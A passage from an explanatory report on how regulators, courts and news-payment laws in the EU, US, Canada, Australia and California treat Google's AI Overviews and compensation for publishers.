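The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google abused a dominant position by using publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment and without letting them refuse unless they gave up search traffic. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI models. It was still open in June 2026, when CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) suggested that the new opt-out might help Google answer the Commission's concerns.

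The opt-out does much more to address the complaint that publishers couldn't refuse than the complaint that they weren't paid. The Commission could still penalize Google for the period before the opt-out existed. Unlike the CMA, the Commission has to prove that Google broke the law, which usually takes years.

In the United States, publishers have had to rely on private lawsuits. Three of them, all filed in federal court in Washington, D.C., are relevant to AI summaries.

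| Plaintiff | Filed | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Helena World Chronicle, a local newspaper publisher in Arkansas | December 2023 | Google used its power over search to take publishers' content and readers, including through early AI products |
| Chegg, an online education company | February 2025 | Google makes websites supply text for AI answers in return for search traffic |
| Penske Media, owner of Rolling Stone and Variety | September 2025 | The same argument, made by a news and entertainment publisher |

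Chegg and Penske call this reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company supplies one thing only if the other side supplies something else. They allege that Google sends publishers visits from search only if they supply text for its summaries. Penske said in its complaint that about 20% of Google searches linking to its sites showed an Overview, and that by the end of 2024 its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google called Penske's claims meritless and argued that Overviews create new opportunities for websites.

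The plaintiffs' case is stronger because Judge Amit Mehta of the same court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But in his September 2025 remedies decision, he declined the Justice Department's request to make Google let publishers opt out of AI uses. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the exchange of text for traffic harmed competition, not only that they lost money.

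At the end of 2025, the court had not decided whether Chegg's or Penske's claims could go to trial. Google's worldwide opt-out control has since weakened the case for a court order, because publishers can now refuse to have their content used in Overviews. It weakens claims for damages less, because Overviews ran in the United States for more than two years before the control became available there.

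### Laws that make platforms pay

Before AI Overviews existed, Canada and Australia passed laws to make platforms pay for news. California reached a settlement with Google instead of passing such a law. Both laws and the settlement grew out of disputes about links and extracts in search results and on social media.

#### Canada

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 requires the largest search and social media companies to bargain with news publishers. Google avoided separate negotiations by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a fund for the whole industry. Private broadcasters can get at most 30% of the fund and the public broadcaster at most 7%, which leaves at least 63% for newspapers and online news sites. No part is reserved for local papers. A publisher generally needs at least two journalists to qualify, which excludes some of the smallest newsrooms.

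Meta refused to pay and in August 2023 removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, including posts by publishers. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and that about 30% of local outlets had stopped being active on social media. Small outlets that had relied on Facebook to find readers may have lost more from Meta's withdrawal than they gained from Google's money.

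The act covers search engines that reproduce any part of a news story or help people reach it, so it could cover an AI Overview with links. This makes little practical difference, because Google pays the same amount whether it shows an Overview for 10% of searches or all of them. The act covers a chatbot only if it counts as a search engine or social network and is large enough.

#### Australia

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 lets the government designate a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. If they can't agree, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. The government has relied on the threat of designation. Meta blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021 and restored it after the government amended the bill. Meta and Google both signed private deals with publishers, which are estimated to total more than A$200 million a year.

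The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much money reached local newspapers. Small publishers did better when they bargained together, as members of the trade association Country Press Australia did with Google. Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals. That December, the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. This would remove the advantage of dropping news.

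The code sets no separate price for AI summaries. A publisher could try to include them in its negotiations with Google, but the publisher's bargaining power would depend on whether the government seemed willing to designate Google under the code.

#### California

California's legislature was considering a bill that would have made platforms pay for news when Google and the state announced an alternative in August 2024. They valued it at nearly $250 million over five years, but that total included taxpayers' money, grants that Google was already making, and funding for an AI program. The state had promised $30 million and Google $15 million for the first year of the deal's journalism fund. In 2025 the state reduced its share to $10 million, and Google cut its own to the same amount.

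That totaled $20 million, which would pay 333 reporters for a year at the $60,000 assumed earlier if newsrooms spent all of it on them. The agreement does not require Google to pay for AI summaries, and publishers gave up a bill that might have created a lasting obligation to pay.

| | Money from platforms | What local papers get | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$100 million a year from Google | A share of the 63% or more left for newspapers and online sites | Meta removed news |
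| Australia | Over A$200 million a year at first, by estimate | Unknown, because contracts are private | Meta blocked news for a week and later let its deals lapse |
| California | $10 million from Google in the first year | A share of a $20 million fund | The legislature dropped its bill, and the state cut its own contribution |

#### If a law charged for AI summaries

A law that charged Google for each AI summary of a news story would carry a different risk from Canada's law, under which publishers lost readers when Meta stopped showing news. If Google responded to the charge by no longer summarizing news, the Courier and the Argus would each go from 60 clicks to 100, and neither would need a payment.

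But Google could also keep the summary and write it from sources the law did not cover, such as the council's website or a foreign web page. Each paper might then get about 58 clicks and no fee. To prevent that, a law would have to make Google pay for summaries on news subjects no matter whose text it used, and somebody would have to decide which subjects count as news and which newspapers deserve the money.
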